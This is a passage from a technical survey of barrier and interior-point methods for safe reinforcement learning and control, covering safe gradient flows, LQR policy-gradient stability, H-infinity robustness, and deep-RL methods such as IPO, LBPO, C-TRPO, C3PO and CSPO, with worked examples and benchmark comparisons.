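for every constraint. Since the margin is −f_i(x), this is the barrier condition with h equal to the margin.

The toy problem is to minimise (x − 2)² subject to x ≤ 1. At x = 0, gradient descent proposes a velocity of 4. With α = 1, the filter reduces it to 1, and the flow follows x = 1 − e^{−t}, reaching 0.63 at time 1, 0.95 at time 3 and 0.993 at time 5. The setting is feasible whenever the engineer stops the flow, a property called **anytime feasibility**. The flow approaches the true answer of 1, whereas the logarithmic barrier with η = 0.1 settles at 0.952.

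The quadratic program also produces a multiplier for each constraint, which measures how strongly the filter has to correct the gradient. In the toy problem, the multiplier starts at 3 and approaches the correct value of 2. The flow recomputes the multiplier at every point, so it avoids the violations that Lagrangian methods can cause while they adjust their multipliers.

Allibhoy and Cortés prove that within the feasible set the cost never rises, and that the flow can rest only at **KKT points**, which are feasible points where the constraints balance the pull of the cost. Without convexity, a KKT point may be only a local minimum, or not a minimum at all. The flow can start slightly outside the limits and return. Raising α lets the flow approach the limits faster. As α grows without bound, the flow becomes projected gradient descent, which follows the gradient until it meets a limit and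 then slides along it. The proofs require that the constraints be smooth and not conflict with one another near the limits.

### What discrete steps lose

A computer cannot follow a continuous flow exactly. *Anytime-Feasible First-Order Optimization via Safe Sequential QCQP* (2025) notes that anytime feasibility is exact in continuous time but "may be lost upon discretization".

In the toy problem, a step of size γ multiplies the margin by 1 − γα, so the search stays feasible if γα is below 1. With a curved limit, a step can break the limit even when the velocity satisfies the barrier condition. Suppose the decision must stay within a circle of radius 1 and is now at (1, 0), on its edge. The barrier condition allows a velocity along the tangent, but a step of 0.1 in that direction leads to (1, 0.1), which is outside the circle.

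The condition fails because it ignores the curvature of the limit. Adding a term proportional to the squared length of the step allows for this curvature by making the step turn slightly inwards. If the term is large enough for the constraint's sharpest possible curvature, every step stays feasible. The engineer therefore has to know a bound on that curvature, as with the step-size rules for noisy constraints. The squared term turns the quadratic program into a quadratically constrained one, which is still convex.

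Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use such a program to update a policy. The constraints are limits on expected costs. Neither their values nor their gradients are known exactly, so the algorithm estimates both by running the current policy for many episodes. They derive how many episodes are enough for an update to a safe policy to produce another safe policy with any chosen probability below one. The policies converge to a neighbourhood of a KKT point, and this neighbourhood shrinks as the estimates improve. They tested the algorithm on a navigation example.

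The chosen failure probability p applies to each update. If p = 0.01 and failures are independent, the chance of completing 100 updates without a failure is only 37%. Raising that chance to 99% requires p of about 0.0001, and therefore more episodes per update.

A second paper by the same researchers, *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow* (2025), presents an algorithm that can reuse episodes from earlier policies. It gives the number of episodes needed to recover from an unsafe policy with a chosen probability, and proves that the policies converge to the set of KKT points themselves with probability one. A safe initial policy is less essential because the algorithm can recover, although the machine runs unsafe policies until recovery succeeds.

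*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes this approach to humanoid and aerial robots. It estimates gradients from the current policy's own runs, so the robot doesn't have to try perturbed policies that might be unsafe. It notes that practical learners often accept some bias in these estimates to reduce noise. More episodes reduce the noise but not the bias, so a large enough bias near a limit could still make an update unsafe.

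## From 2018: control costs that are already barriers against instability

The methods so far add something to keep a controller within its limits, such as a barrier term, a change of coordinates or a filter. In one classical control problem, the limit is stability, which means that every controller the learner tries must bring the machine back to its target. The ordinary cost in this problem already grows without bound as a controller approaches instability, so nothing has to be added.

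### The linear quadratic regulator

The **linear quadratic regulator** (LQR) controls a machine whose next state is Ax + Bu, where x is the state, u is the input, and A and B are fixed matrices. It minimizes the sum of xᵀQx + uᵀRu over all future steps, where Q and R weight deviation and effort. The best controller is u = −Kx, where the matrix K is called the feedback gain. An engineer who knows A and B can compute the best K directly, while a learner without a model can start from a working gain and improve it by gradient steps.

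Suppose a machine's deviation from its target grows by 20% per step if nobody intervenes, so that x⁺ = 1.2x + u. With u = −kx, each step multiplies the deviation by 1.2 − k. The deviation dies out only if this multiplier is between −1 and 1, so k must lie between 0.2 and 2.2. With unit weights and a starting deviation of 1, the costs form a geometric series with the sum

C(k) = (1 + k²)/(1 − (1.2 − k)²).

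| Gain k | Multiplier | Cost | Slope of the cost | Step size that carries k to the edge of the stable range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.95 | 0.05 | 13 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 2.45 | −4.8 | 0.36 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 5.7 | −51 | 0.037 |
| 0.21 | 0.99 | 52 | −5,200 | 0.0004 |

Close to k = 0.2, the cost is about 0.52 divided by the distance to the edge, so it rises much faster than a logarithm. This cost is the objective itself, so it has no barrier parameter, and its minimum, at k = 0.794, is the true optimum.

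Stability is a modest requirement, however. A gain of 0.21 is stable, but the machine needs 69 steps to halve its deviation.

### Why descent keeps the gain stable

*Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Fazel, Ge and colleagues, 2018) proved that gradient descent on K reaches the best gain from any stabilising start, provided that the step size is small enough and the starting states vary in every direction. The result is surprising because the problem is not convex. The paper gives an example with three state variables in which two gains each bring the machine to rest, but their average makes it unstable.

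Their proof uses gradient domination, which means the suboptimality gap is at most a constant times the squared norm of the gradient. Any gain with zero gradient must therefore be optimal, so the search cannot get stuck at a suboptimal local minimum.

Stability follows from the shape of the cost. *LQR through the Lens of First Order Methods* (2019) shows that the gains with a cost below any given level form a closed, bounded set that stays clear of the edge of the stable region. In the example, the gains whose cost is no higher than that of k = 0.3 lie between 0.3 and 1.74, at least 0.1 from either edge. A move of less than 0.1 therefore cannot make the machine unstable. If the move also lowers the cost, the new gain stays in the set, and the next move can be just as long. This argument holds for any method that lowers the cost at every step.

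A step that is too large can still leave the stable region. Starting from k = 0.3, a step size of 0.01 leads to k = 0.81, close to the optimum, but a step size of 0.05 leads to k = 2.86, where the deviation changes sign and grows by 66% at every step. The true cost there is infinite, but the formula for C(k) gives −5.2. A program that only checks whether the formula's value has fallen would accept this gain, so a separate stability check is needed.

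A safe step size depends on the starting cost. *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (2026) sets the step size to 1 divided by the largest curvature of the cost among gains that cost no more than the starting gain, and proves that gradient descent then never leaves this set. Starting from k = 0.3, the largest curvature is about 1,040. The curvature near the optimum is only 7, so each tenfold reduction in the error takes about 340 steps. Starting from k = 0.21, the same reduction would take about 340,000 steps.

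The **natural policy gradient** avoids most of this slowdown. Fazel and colleagues write the ordinary gradient as 2EΣ, where Σ adds up the products xxᵀ along the machine's path. Near the edge, deviations die out slowly, so Σ becomes very large. The natural gradient removes Σ and moves along −E. In the example, the longest step that the theory allows leads to

k′ = 1.2C/(1 + C),

where C is the current cost. Since C is at least 1, the new gain always lies between 0.6 and 1.2, however close to the edge the old one was. From k = 0.3, the search moves to 1.02, 0.81 and 0.794.

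### When the cost misses an instability

The cost rises at the edge of stability only if every motion that could grow adds to it. *A Lifted Hessian-Riemannian Gradient Flow for LQR Synthesis under Passivity Constraints* (2026) ensures this by summing the costs from starting states along every axis and assuming that no motion can persist without adding to the cost.

Liu (2026), in *Boundary Collisions and Weak Excitation in LQR Policy-Gradient Flows*, examines what happens when the starting states don't cover every direction. One example has two state variables, and every run starts with the second at zero. If the gain ignores the first variable, the second stays at zero throughout. The cost is then 0.5 even if the second variable would grow without limit after the slightest disturbance.

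This gap in the cost can mislead a learner as well as an evaluator. Liu proves that exact gradient descent in continuous time, started from any gain in a certain region of stable gains, reaches the edge of stability in finite time while the cost keeps falling. This can happen even if the machine's motion spreads to every direction before then.

Varying the starts in the missing directions restores the guarantee. The smallest stability margin near the former collision is proportional to √ε, where ε is the strength of the variation, so variation a hundred times weaker leaves a tenth of the margin. Test runs that all start from the same position are therefore a poor basis for tuning a gain, unless disturbances push the machine in every direction.

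### A robustness limit at which the cost stays finite

A gain can also be stable in the model but unstable on the real machine. If deviations grow by 22% per step instead of the modeled 20%, a gain of 0.21 fails.

One remedy is to average the cost over several possible machines. If the growth factor may be either 1.2 or 1.4, the average is infinite unless k lies between 0.4 and 2.2, where both machines are stable. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026) proves that an average over any finite list of machines grows without bound at the edge of the set of gains that stabilise them all. The result does not cover machines outside the list.

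Robust control handles a range of model errors by limiting the **H-infinity norm** (H∞), the largest factor by which the controlled machine amplifies a sustained oscillating disturbance at any frequency. If the norm is below M, no stable unmodelled effect with an amplification below 1/M can make the machine unstable. In the example, the norm for deviation and input together is √(1 + k²)/(1 − |1.2 − k|), which is 2.1 at k = 0.8 and 102 at k = 0.21. With M = 5, the gain k must be between 0.417 and 1.79.

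Zhang, Hu and Başar (2019) studied gradient methods under this limit in *Policy Optimization for H₂ Linear Control with H∞ Robustness Guarantee*. The costs they used are upper bounds on the ordinary cost that also account for disturbances. They found that these costs can stay finite at the robustness limit, so the argument from the previous sections fails.

The example shows why. Write a for the multiplier 1.2 − k. The ordinary cost P solves a linear equation,

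(1 − a²)P = 1 + k²,

and grows without bound as 1 − a² approaches zero. The simplest of the new costs is the smaller solution of a quadratic equation,

P² − [M²(1 − a²) + 1 + k²]P + M²(1 + k²) = 0.

At the robustness limit, the two solutions for the cost P merge at P = M√(1 + k²), and beyond that limit there is no real solution. The cost is therefore 5.42 at k = 0.417 and undefined for any smaller gain.

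A lower cost no longer means that the gain is well within the limit. A step from k = 1.7 to k = 0.42 would lower the cost from 5.76 to 4.67 but leave the gain only 0.003 from the limit.

Another of the costs, −M² log(1 − P/M²), has the logarithmic form of a barrier but is still finite when the gain reaches its robustness limit. In the example, P is 5.42 at that limit and the cost is only 6.1. The cost becomes infinite only when P reaches M², which is 25.

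### Implicit regularisation

Zhang and colleagues proved that the natural policy gradient and Gauss-Newton methods nevertheless keep every gain within the robustness limit, provided the first gain is within it and the step size is suitable. The Gauss-Newton method also rescales the step by the cost's curvature. They call this result **implicit regularisation** because neither method has a mechanism designed to enforce the limit.

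The proof shows that the certificate for the old gain almost certifies the new one.

1. A gain K satisfies the limit exactly when some positive definite matrix P satisfies two inequalities. In the example, they are P < M² and a²P̃ + 1 + k² − P < 0, where P̃ = M²P/(M² − P).
2. The P that gives the cost of the current gain satisfies the first inequality, and makes the left side of the second exactly zero.
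3. With this P held fixed, a full Gauss-Newton step chooses the gain that makes the left side as small as possible. It therefore cannot rise above zero.
4. A slight change to P makes the inequality strict, so the new gain satisfies the limit too.
5. The changed P also certifies the old gain. The inequalities are convex in K once P is fixed, so P certifies every gain between the two, and shorter steps are safe as well.

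For the natural gradient, a similar argument works if the step size is at most 1/(2‖R + BᵀP̃B‖). In the example, both methods can move from k = 0.42 to k = 1.02. This lowers the left side of the inequality from zero to −2.4 and the H∞ norm from 4.9 to 1.7. The ordinary gradient is much larger near the limit, and a step of size 0.02 along it from k = 0.42 leads to k = 2.46, where the machine is unstable.

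Both methods also converge to the best gain. Zhang and colleagues could not prove that the ordinary gradient stays within the limit for any fixed step size. They tested it on a machine with three state variables, starting with a norm only 0.001% below the limit. In one passage they report that all the methods stayed within the limit in this test, but in another they report that the ordinary gradient violated it even with a step size of 0.0000001.

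They also compared their methods with HIFOO, an established software package for this kind of design, in 100 runs on another machine. HIFOO and the new methods both kept the gain's norm within a limit of 5. HIFOO's gains had an average norm of 3.44 with a limit of 3 and 2.87 with a limit of 1, while the new methods never exceeded either limit. With the limit of 1, the new methods took 4.7 seconds against HIFOO's 1.8, because they spent more than 90% of that time on a random search for a first gain within the limit. On a real machine, that search would involve trying gains that exceed the limit.

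Other ways to enforce the limit have drawbacks. Projection replaces a gain outside the limit with the nearest one inside, but that gain is hard to compute because the limit applies to every frequency at once. Repeatedly shortening the step until the new gain is acceptable may stall, because the cost is not smooth enough near the limit to guarantee progress.

An explicit logarithmic barrier on the margin M − ‖T(K)‖∞, where ‖T(K)‖∞ is the norm under gain K, would make the objective infinite at the limit again. The engineer could then use any descent method with a small enough step, and could treat other limits the same way, but would have to compute the norm and its slope at every step, choose η and accept some loss of accuracy. Implicit regularisation requires none of this, but Zhang and colleagues proved it only for particular update directions on linear machines with this one type of limit.

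### Estimating the gradient from data

Without a model, a learner has to estimate the gradient from test runs. Fazel and colleagues' method perturbs the gain by a fixed distance r in random directions and runs the machine with each perturbed gain. It then averages the perturbations, weighting each by its measured cost. The perturbed gains must be stable too, so at k = 0.21, r must be less than 0.01.

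Test runs are also finite, so their cost is finite even when the machine is unstable. Over ten steps, the cost is 9.6 with the stable gain of 0.21 and 11.3 with the unstable gain of 0.19, so no barrier between them appears in the measurements. Over 100 steps, the costs are 45 and 326. A learner near the stability boundary therefore needs long runs to detect it, but an unstable machine does the most damage in long runs.

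Fazel and colleagues prove that if the runs are numerous and long enough and the perturbations are small enough, the resulting gain is nearly optimal with probability above 1 − e^{−d}, where d is the number of state variables (95% for three variables). They show that the data required grows only polynomially with the difficulty of the problem, but they don't give the exponents. The bounds also depend on the sizes of A and B, so an engineer who wants the guarantee still needs some knowledge of the machine.

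Li and Xie (2026) prove a stronger result in *(Cheap) Stochastic Policy Gradient Converges with High Probability for Linear Quadratic Regulator*. For any chosen failure probability p, their method has probability 1 − p of both keeping the machine stable throughout and reaching a gain whose cost is within ε of the optimum. The number of interactions with the machine is proportional to 1/ε and grows only as a power of log(1/p), so a much smaller p need not require much more data.

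More data doesn't remove the bias in gradient estimates that ordinary least squares produces when noise affects the variables on both sides of the regression. Song, Gros and Iannelli (2025) point out this bias in *Sample-Efficient Model-Free Policy Gradient Methods for Stochastic LQR via Robust Linear Regression* and correct it with a different estimator.

Errors in the estimated direction are a greater concern under the robustness limit. With the ordinary LQR cost, a small enough step in a roughly correct direction keeps the machine stable. Implicit regularisation relies on a specific direction, and a step along an estimate of it may cross the robustness limit if the controller is already close.

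That direction is also harder to estimate, because Zhang and colleagues know of no direct way to use recorded runs to obtain the factor that the natural gradient removes. They propose treating the problem as a game in which one learner trains the worst possible disturbance and another improves the controller against it. The first learner must choose the disturbance at every step, which is easy in a simulator but may be impossible on a real machine. *Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design* (2021) later established how much data such methods need for tasks of fixed length and showed that its algorithms preserve a certain level of robustness while they learn.

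## From 2019: logarithmic barriers in deep reinforcement learning

The cost of a linear quadratic regulator acts as a barrier because it grows without limit when the machine is unstable. Most reinforcement learning tasks have no such link between reward and safety. A robot that collects apples among bombs may get more reward by taking risks, so an engineer who wants a barrier has to add one. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network with thousands of parameters, and the learner can only estimate the policy's reward and cost from recorded episodes.

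### Interior-point Policy Optimization

Liu, Ding and Liu (2019), in *IPO*, added a logarithmic barrier to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a popular method for training such networks. PPO runs the current policy for some episodes and then makes the better actions more likely. For each recorded action, the advantage A estimates how much better the action was than the policy's average in that state. The ratio r is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. PPO maximises the average of

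min(rA, clip(r)A),

where clip(r) keeps r within a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. Making a good action more than 20% more likely therefore brings no further gain, which discourages large changes based on old data.

Interior-point Policy Optimization (IPO) maximises this average plus

η Σ log(d_i − C_i),

where C_i is the policy's expected total cost of type i and d_i is the limit on it. Liu and colleagues write 1/t for η. The slope of each barrier term is the slope of the cost multiplied by −η/margin, so IPO works like a Lagrangian method that recalculates its multiplier from the current margin at every update. With η = 0.02, the multiplier is 0.2 at a margin of 0.1 and 2 at a margin of 0.01.

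Liu and colleagues compared IPO with constrained policy optimisation (CPO) and a primal-dual method on three simulated tasks, with ten random seeds for each. In Point-Gather, a robot collects two apples among eight bombs and may hit at most 0.1 bombs per episode on average. In Point-Circle, it earns reward for running around a circle but must stay in a smaller safe region, with a cost limit of 5. In HalfCheetah-Safe, a two-legged robot must run without exceeding a speed limit, with a cost limit of 50.

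IPO finished with more reward and less cost than CPO on all three tasks, although CPO converged faster. The primal-dual method reached similar results to IPO on Point-Gather but varied more during training. On HalfCheetah-Safe, it met the limit but earned the least reward. It did worst on Point-Circle, which Liu and colleagues attribute to a poor choice of initial multiplier and learning rate, so IPO's advantage over this method is partly that it is easier to tune. IPO also handled two limits at once, and limits on the average cost per step, which CPO doesn't support.

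When Liu and colleagues relaxed the Point-Gather limit to 1, IPO and CPO both earned about as much reward as methods without constraints. CPO's policies hit about one bomb per episode, and IPO's hit about 0.25. With a barrier, extra margin improves the objective somewhat even far from the limit, whereas CPO only requires the cost to stay within the limit.

A larger t, meaning a smaller η, raised both reward and cost and slowed convergence. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest finding t by binary search, starting from a large value and reducing it until the policy satisfies its constraints. Each trial requires a complete training run. But a strict logarithmic barrier has its optimum inside the limits for every η, so this search should be unnecessary. If some values of t produce infeasible policies, the barrier is not keeping the learner within the limits.

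### What the accuracy bound covers

Liu and colleagues state that IPO's suboptimality gap is at most m/t, or mη in the notation used here. Their proof follows the one for convex problems in the section on interior-point methods, including the step that treats a point of zero slope as the minimum of the Lagrangian. That step requires convexity, which is not guaranteed when the variables are a neural network's parameters.

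A CMDP with finitely many states and actions can be made convex by optimizing over how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there, because expected reward and expected cost are both linear in these frequencies. The bound then holds for the best policy under the barrier. A network that can represent every policy would have the same bound at its global optimum, but gradient steps might never reach that optimum.

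The theorem also bounds the gap in PPO's clipped objective rather than in the reward itself. This objective is a good guide to the reward only near the policy that collected the data, so even where the bound is valid, it applies to the best result of a single update, not to the policy at the end of training.

The bound also doesn't help with feasibility, because a smaller η makes the limit harder to respect. Suppose the robot could earn five more units of reward by hitting one more bomb per episode. The correct multiplier is then about 5, and the barrier's optimum has a margin of η/5, which is 0.004 for η = 0.02. If the robot hits a bomb in one episode out of ten, the number of bombs per episode has a standard deviation of 0.3. Measuring the average with a standard error as small as the margin takes about 5,600 episodes. Halving η halves the bound on the gap, but it also halves the margin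 and quadruples the number of episodes needed.

### When a policy starts or lands outside the limit

IPO's update does not guarantee that the next policy is feasible. The step-size rules in the first section shrink each step along with the margin, but IPO uses an ordinary learning rate. Liu and colleagues suggest the optimiser Adam, which rescales the gradient so that each parameter moves by roughly the learning rate, however steep the barrier is. Usmanova and colleagues point out that standard analyses of stochastic gradient descent with a preset step size assume bounded slopes, which a logarithmic barrier does not have, so those analyses do not provide a guarantee either. Proofs that every policy is feasible, such as Ni and Kamgarpour's, came later and apply to more restricted methods.

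The learner also has to estimate its margin. Suppose the limit is 25, the cost of an episode has a standard deviation of 20, and the learner averages 20 episodes, giving a standard error of 4.5. A policy with a true expected cost of 27 will appear to satisfy the limit in about a third of measurements, and one with a true expected cost of 23 will appear to violate it equally often.

Many runs start outside the limit. In Point-Gather, the randomly initialised policy hit about 0.8 bombs per episode, against a limit of 0.1. The margin was therefore −0.7, where the logarithm is undefined, and Liu and colleagues do not explain how their program handled this. A program that calculates only the logarithm's slope would reward the robot for hitting bombs, because its multiplier would be negative (0.02/(−0.7), or about −0.03, with η = 0.02).

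A programmer therefore has to add a rule for this case, such as replacing any negative or very large multiplier with a fixed maximum. The barrier then becomes an ordinary penalty outside the limit, and if the maximum is too low, the policy can settle there permanently.

### A barrier in every state

*Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization* (Sikchi, Zhou and Held, 2021) applies a barrier in each state instead of a single barrier to the total cost. Its method, LBPO, builds on work by Yinlam Chow and colleagues, who used Lyapunov functions to turn a limit on expected total cost into a limit for each state. Costs are discounted, so a cost k steps ahead is multiplied by γᵏ, where γ is slightly less than 1.

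1. Start from a policy with an expected total cost C below the limit d.
2. Calculate the allowance ε = (1 − γ)(d − C).
3. In each state, let q be the rise in expected future cost if the robot takes the new policy's action once and then returns to the old policy. Require q to be no more than ε.
4. The new policy's total cost exceeds the old one's by the discounted sum of q along its path. This is at most ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε/(1 − γ) = d − C, so the new policy satisfies the limit.

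With γ = 0.99, a limit of 25 and a current cost of 15, the allowance is 0.1. Even if the new policy uses all of it in every state, the total cost rises by only 10. The method is somewhat cautious, because the policy cannot use most of its budget in one state where that would be especially useful.

LBPO minimises the average, over the states that the current policy visits, of

−Q(s, π(s)) − η log(ε − q(s)),

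where Q is the expected future reward of the new policy's action. If there are several constraints, each adds its own barrier term. The update must also stay within a **trust region**, a set of policies close to the current one. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical policies and grows as their action probabilities differ more.

If the estimates of future cost are exact and the condition holds in every state, the new policy is safe. The practical update is weaker because it replaces the objective with a linear approximation at the current policy, where q is zero in every state, and then moves to the edge of the trust region. It uses only the barrier's slope at the starting point, η/ε, and doesn't use its steep part. Even so, when the cost is 24.9 instead of 15, ε is a hundred times smaller and the slope a hundred times larger, so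 the update mainly reduces cost. Sikchi and colleagues recommend a larger η to compensate for errors in the estimated costs.

LBPO must start from a safe policy. Sikchi and colleagues suggest using a simple hand-designed controller, but in their experiments they trained the initial policy on the safety objective alone. On a real robot, that training could itself violate the safety limit.

They tested LBPO on 12 tasks in Safety Gym, where three simulated robots have to reach goals or push boxes among obstacles. Unusually, they report the share of unsafe policies during training. The table gives averages over the eight tasks for the two simpler robots, Point and Car.

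| Method | Unsafe policies during training | Final return as a share of PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| LBPO | 6% | 38% |
| Chow's Lyapunov method with projection | 49% | 30% |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 53% | 47% |
| CPO | 55% | 21% |

Most of LBPO's 6% came from one task, PointGoal2, where 34% of its policies were unsafe. Sikchi and colleagues could not find safe policies for that task even by training on cost alone. On the other seven tasks, the share was at most 4%. LBPO produced far fewer unsafe policies than the other methods, with relatively little loss of reward. CPO and Chow's method also have safety proofs for their ideal updates, yet about half of their policies were unsafe. Sikchi and colleagues conclude that these two methods rely mostly on a recovery rule that reduces the cost after a violation.

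With the third robot, a four-legged one called Doggo, LBPO produced no unsafe policies. But its final return was at most 1.2% of PPO's, so the robot learned almost nothing useful.

### Barriers that continue past the limit

A relaxed barrier can also handle policies outside the limit, as in predictive control and Zhang and colleagues' vehicle learner. In 2024, Baohe Zhang and colleagues proposed a constrained reinforcement learner with a smoothed logarithmic barrier.

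Such a learner maximises expected reward minus ηB(s), where s is the margin and B is a relaxed barrier that continues below δ along a curve or a straight line. These extensions differ in their multiplier, which is how much reward the learner would give up to avoid one more unit of cost. For margins below δ, the multiplier is η(2δ − s)/δ² with the usual quadratic extension and η/δ with a straight line.

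With a limit of 25 and η and δ both equal to 1, both versions have a multiplier of 1 at a cost of 24. At a cost of 30, the quadratic version's multiplier is 7, while the linear version's stays at 1. The linear version's constant multiplier prevents one bad cost estimate from causing an enormous update. But if each extra unit of cost brings four units of reward, the linear version never stops the cost from rising, while the quadratic version settles at a cost of 27.

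These barriers always give the learner a direction to follow, even when it starts outside the limit. As in predictive control, however, they keep the result within the limit only if they are steep enough at the limit to match the pull towards higher cost, and the strength of that pull is unknown before training.

A related method, P2BPO, uses the softplus function log(1 + eᶻ), where z is the predicted cost minus the limit. Softplus is near zero well within the limit and nearly linear well beyond it. Its slope never exceeds 1, so without an extra weight it has the same weakness as the linear extension.

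### A barrier in the trust region

Nikola Milosevic, Johannes Müller and Nico Scherf left the objective unchanged and put the barrier in the trust region. In *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024), they introduced Constrained Trust Region Policy Optimization (C-TRPO). Let u be the predicted fraction of the current margin that remains after an update. C-TRPO maximises the predicted gain in reward subject to

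KL divergence + β(u − log u − 1) ≤ ρ,

where β is the weight of the barrier and ρ is the size of the trust region. The barrier part is zero if the margin stays the same (u = 1) and goes to infinity as the margin disappears (u = 0).

With β = 1 and ρ = 0.01, one update can use up at most about 13% of the margin. If the current cost is 15 and the limit is 25, the next policy's predicted cost can be at most 16.3. If every update uses as much of the margin as it can and the predictions are right, the cost is 22.7 after ten updates and 24.9 after thirty. The policy can keep approaching the limit without reaching it, much as a control barrier function lets a vehicle approach a wall.

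The barrier restricts only the change from one policy to the next, so it does not hold the final policy at a fixed distance from the limit. *Embedding Safety into RL* proves that a continuous-time version of the method converges to the optimal safe policy, whereas a fixed barrier in the objective leaves a bias. For a finite CMDP, the policies stay close to the central path, and further training has the same effect as lowering η.

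The guarantee that every policy in the trust region is safe holds only for an idealised update with exact costs. The practical algorithm predicts the new policy's cost from the old policy's episodes and approximates the trust region with a quadratic. If an error pushes the policy's cost over the limit, the barrier is undefined. C-TRPO then ignores the reward and reduces the cost until the policy is feasible again. It delays returning to maximising reward so that it does not alternate between the two modes.

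The barrier also slows movement away from the limit. With the same β and ρ, a policy with a margin of 0.1 can increase that margin to only about 0.115 in one update. The policy therefore stays near the limit for many updates, and a small error there can cause a violation. Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar problem in a safety layer that corrects a robot's individual actions. They changed the layer so that it doesn't correct actions that move the robot away from a limit. In simulation, the robots learned faster, and violations were generally lower or similar except in the first epochs.

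### A receding penalty

C-TRPO's updates require expensive calculations with second derivatives. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, replace them with PPO and a simple penalty. Let b be the current margin and a the predicted rise in expected cost. Their method, C3PO, maximises PPO's objective minus

κ max(0, a − min(b, wb)),

where κ sets the strength of the penalty and w is between 0 and 1.

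While the cost is below the limit, it can rise by a fraction w of the margin between them without penalty. Milosevic and colleagues use w = 0.05, so if the cost is 15 and the limit is 25, the first 0.5 of any rise is not penalized. This allowance shrinks with the margin, and the policy can approach the limit gradually. Unlike C-TRPO, the method never penalizes lowering the cost.

C3PO needs no separate recovery mode for when the current policy is outside the limit. In that case, b is negative and min(b, wb) equals b, so at a cost of 27, for example, the update avoids a penalty only if it is predicted to lower the cost by at least 2.

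Milosevic and colleagues prove that, for updates that raise the cost without using up the margin, a suitable w gives the same best policy as a barrier in the trust region if κ is large enough. The minimum κ is the multiplier of the constrained problem, which is usually unknown. The proof treats the probability of each action in each state as a separate variable, which makes the update a convex problem, but this doesn't hold for a network's parameters. The proof also assumes correct predictions, so it doesn't guarantee that the policies C3PO runs are feasible.

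C3PO allows unsafe policies during training, so it does not provide safe exploration. In the reported results, its policies are feasible for most iterations, which falls short of the "strict feasibility during training" claimed in the paper's introduction.

### Benchmark results from 2025 and 2026

Milosevic and colleagues tested C3PO and seven other methods on eight tasks in Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. They trained each method for 10 million steps with five random seeds and a cost limit of 25. The table omits plain PPO, which does not use the limit and exceeded it on every task. P3O uses C3PO's penalty with w = 1, so the penalty applies only when the predicted cost exceeds the limit.

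| Method | Tasks with average final cost above 25 | Highest average final cost |
|---|---|---|
| C-TRPO | 2 of 8 | 34.0 |
| P3O | 2 of 8 | 40.9 |
| C3PO | 2 of 8 | 53.4 |
| PPO with a controlled multiplier | 3 of 8 | 33.3 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 4 of 8 | 39.2 |
| CPO | 5 of 8 | 33.5 |
| P2BPO | 5 of 8 | 125 |

Milosevic and colleagues conclude that C3PO earns more reward than earlier penalty methods and keeps more strictly to the limits. The results for individual tasks are more mixed. On PointGoal, C3PO earned a reward of 23.8 against P3O's 5.7, but its cost was 37.9 against 17.1. P3O earned more than C3PO on three of the four locomotion tasks, though its cost was 27 on one of them. C3PO's clearest success was on PointPush, where it earned 4.5 within the limit and no other method earned more than 1.1. Milosevic and colleagues suggest that P2BPO's very high costs may result from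 its lack of a penalty coefficient.

Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, compared two barrier methods, IPO and C-TRPO, with their own primal-dual method. CSPO uses an ordinary Lagrange multiplier while the policy is within its limit. When the cost exceeds the limit by g, it increases the multiplier by

αg/‖∇g‖²,

where ∇g is the gradient of the cost with respect to the network's parameters and α is between 0 and 1. For a linear constraint and a step size of 1, this addition alone would remove a fraction α of the violation. The correction is stronger where the cost responds weakly to the parameters and gentler where a large step could overshoot.

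CSPO has the same KKT points as the original constrained problem, so it avoids the bias of a fixed barrier. Belouadah and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the update converges to an approximate KKT point. CSPO begins its correction only after a violation, so neither result guarantees that policies stay feasible during training.

They ran each method on nine Safety Gymnasium tasks, again with five seeds, 10 million steps and a cost limit of 25. The figures are averages over the last 100 of 500 training epochs, excluding the highest and lowest quarters of the results.

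| Task | IPO reward | IPO cost | C-TRPO reward | C-TRPO cost | CSPO reward | CSPO cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,124 | 26.6 | 3,043 | 18.0 | 3,232 | 24.5 |
| Humanoid | 6,270 | 30.4 | 5,451 | 15.9 | 6,497 | 18.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,826 | 23.8 | 2,749 | 15.3 | 2,008 | 15.5 |
| Hopper | 186 | 27.1 | 1,597 | 23.2 | 1,692 | 7.1 |
| Swimmer | 45 | 25.6 | 68 | 16.5 | 91 | 4.8 |
| CarButton | 1.13 | 34.7 | 0.65 | 34.8 | 0.70 | 23.4 |
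| CarGoal | 27.4 | 27.1 | 23.1 | 28.3 | 27.1 | 24.0 |
| PointButton | 7.9 | 28.6 | 6.5 | 28.9 | 10.2 | 24.4 |
| PointGoal | 23.4 | 27.5 | 19.3 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 23.7 |

IPO ended above the limit on eight of the nine tasks, and on six of those it exceeded the limit by less than 4. Training with a strict logarithmic barrier could not settle there, because the logarithm is undefined above the limit. IPO must therefore have relied on whatever finite substitute the program uses in that region, and the substitute was too weak to bring it back within the limit.

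C-TRPO did better. It met the limit on all five locomotion tasks, usually staying well below it, but exceeded it on three of the four navigation tasks. Separate research groups got similar results for C-TRPO on the six tasks the two benchmarks share, including a cost of about 34 on CarButton, which makes it less likely that poor settings explain its failures there.

CSPO was the only one of the three to meet the limit on every task, and it earned more reward than C-TRPO on eight. However, its designers ran the comparison, and they chose α separately for locomotion and navigation while using published or standard settings for other methods. With five seeds, some differences are also smaller than the uncertainty. Even so, the results don't support the idea that a barrier is necessary or sufficient for a good final policy.

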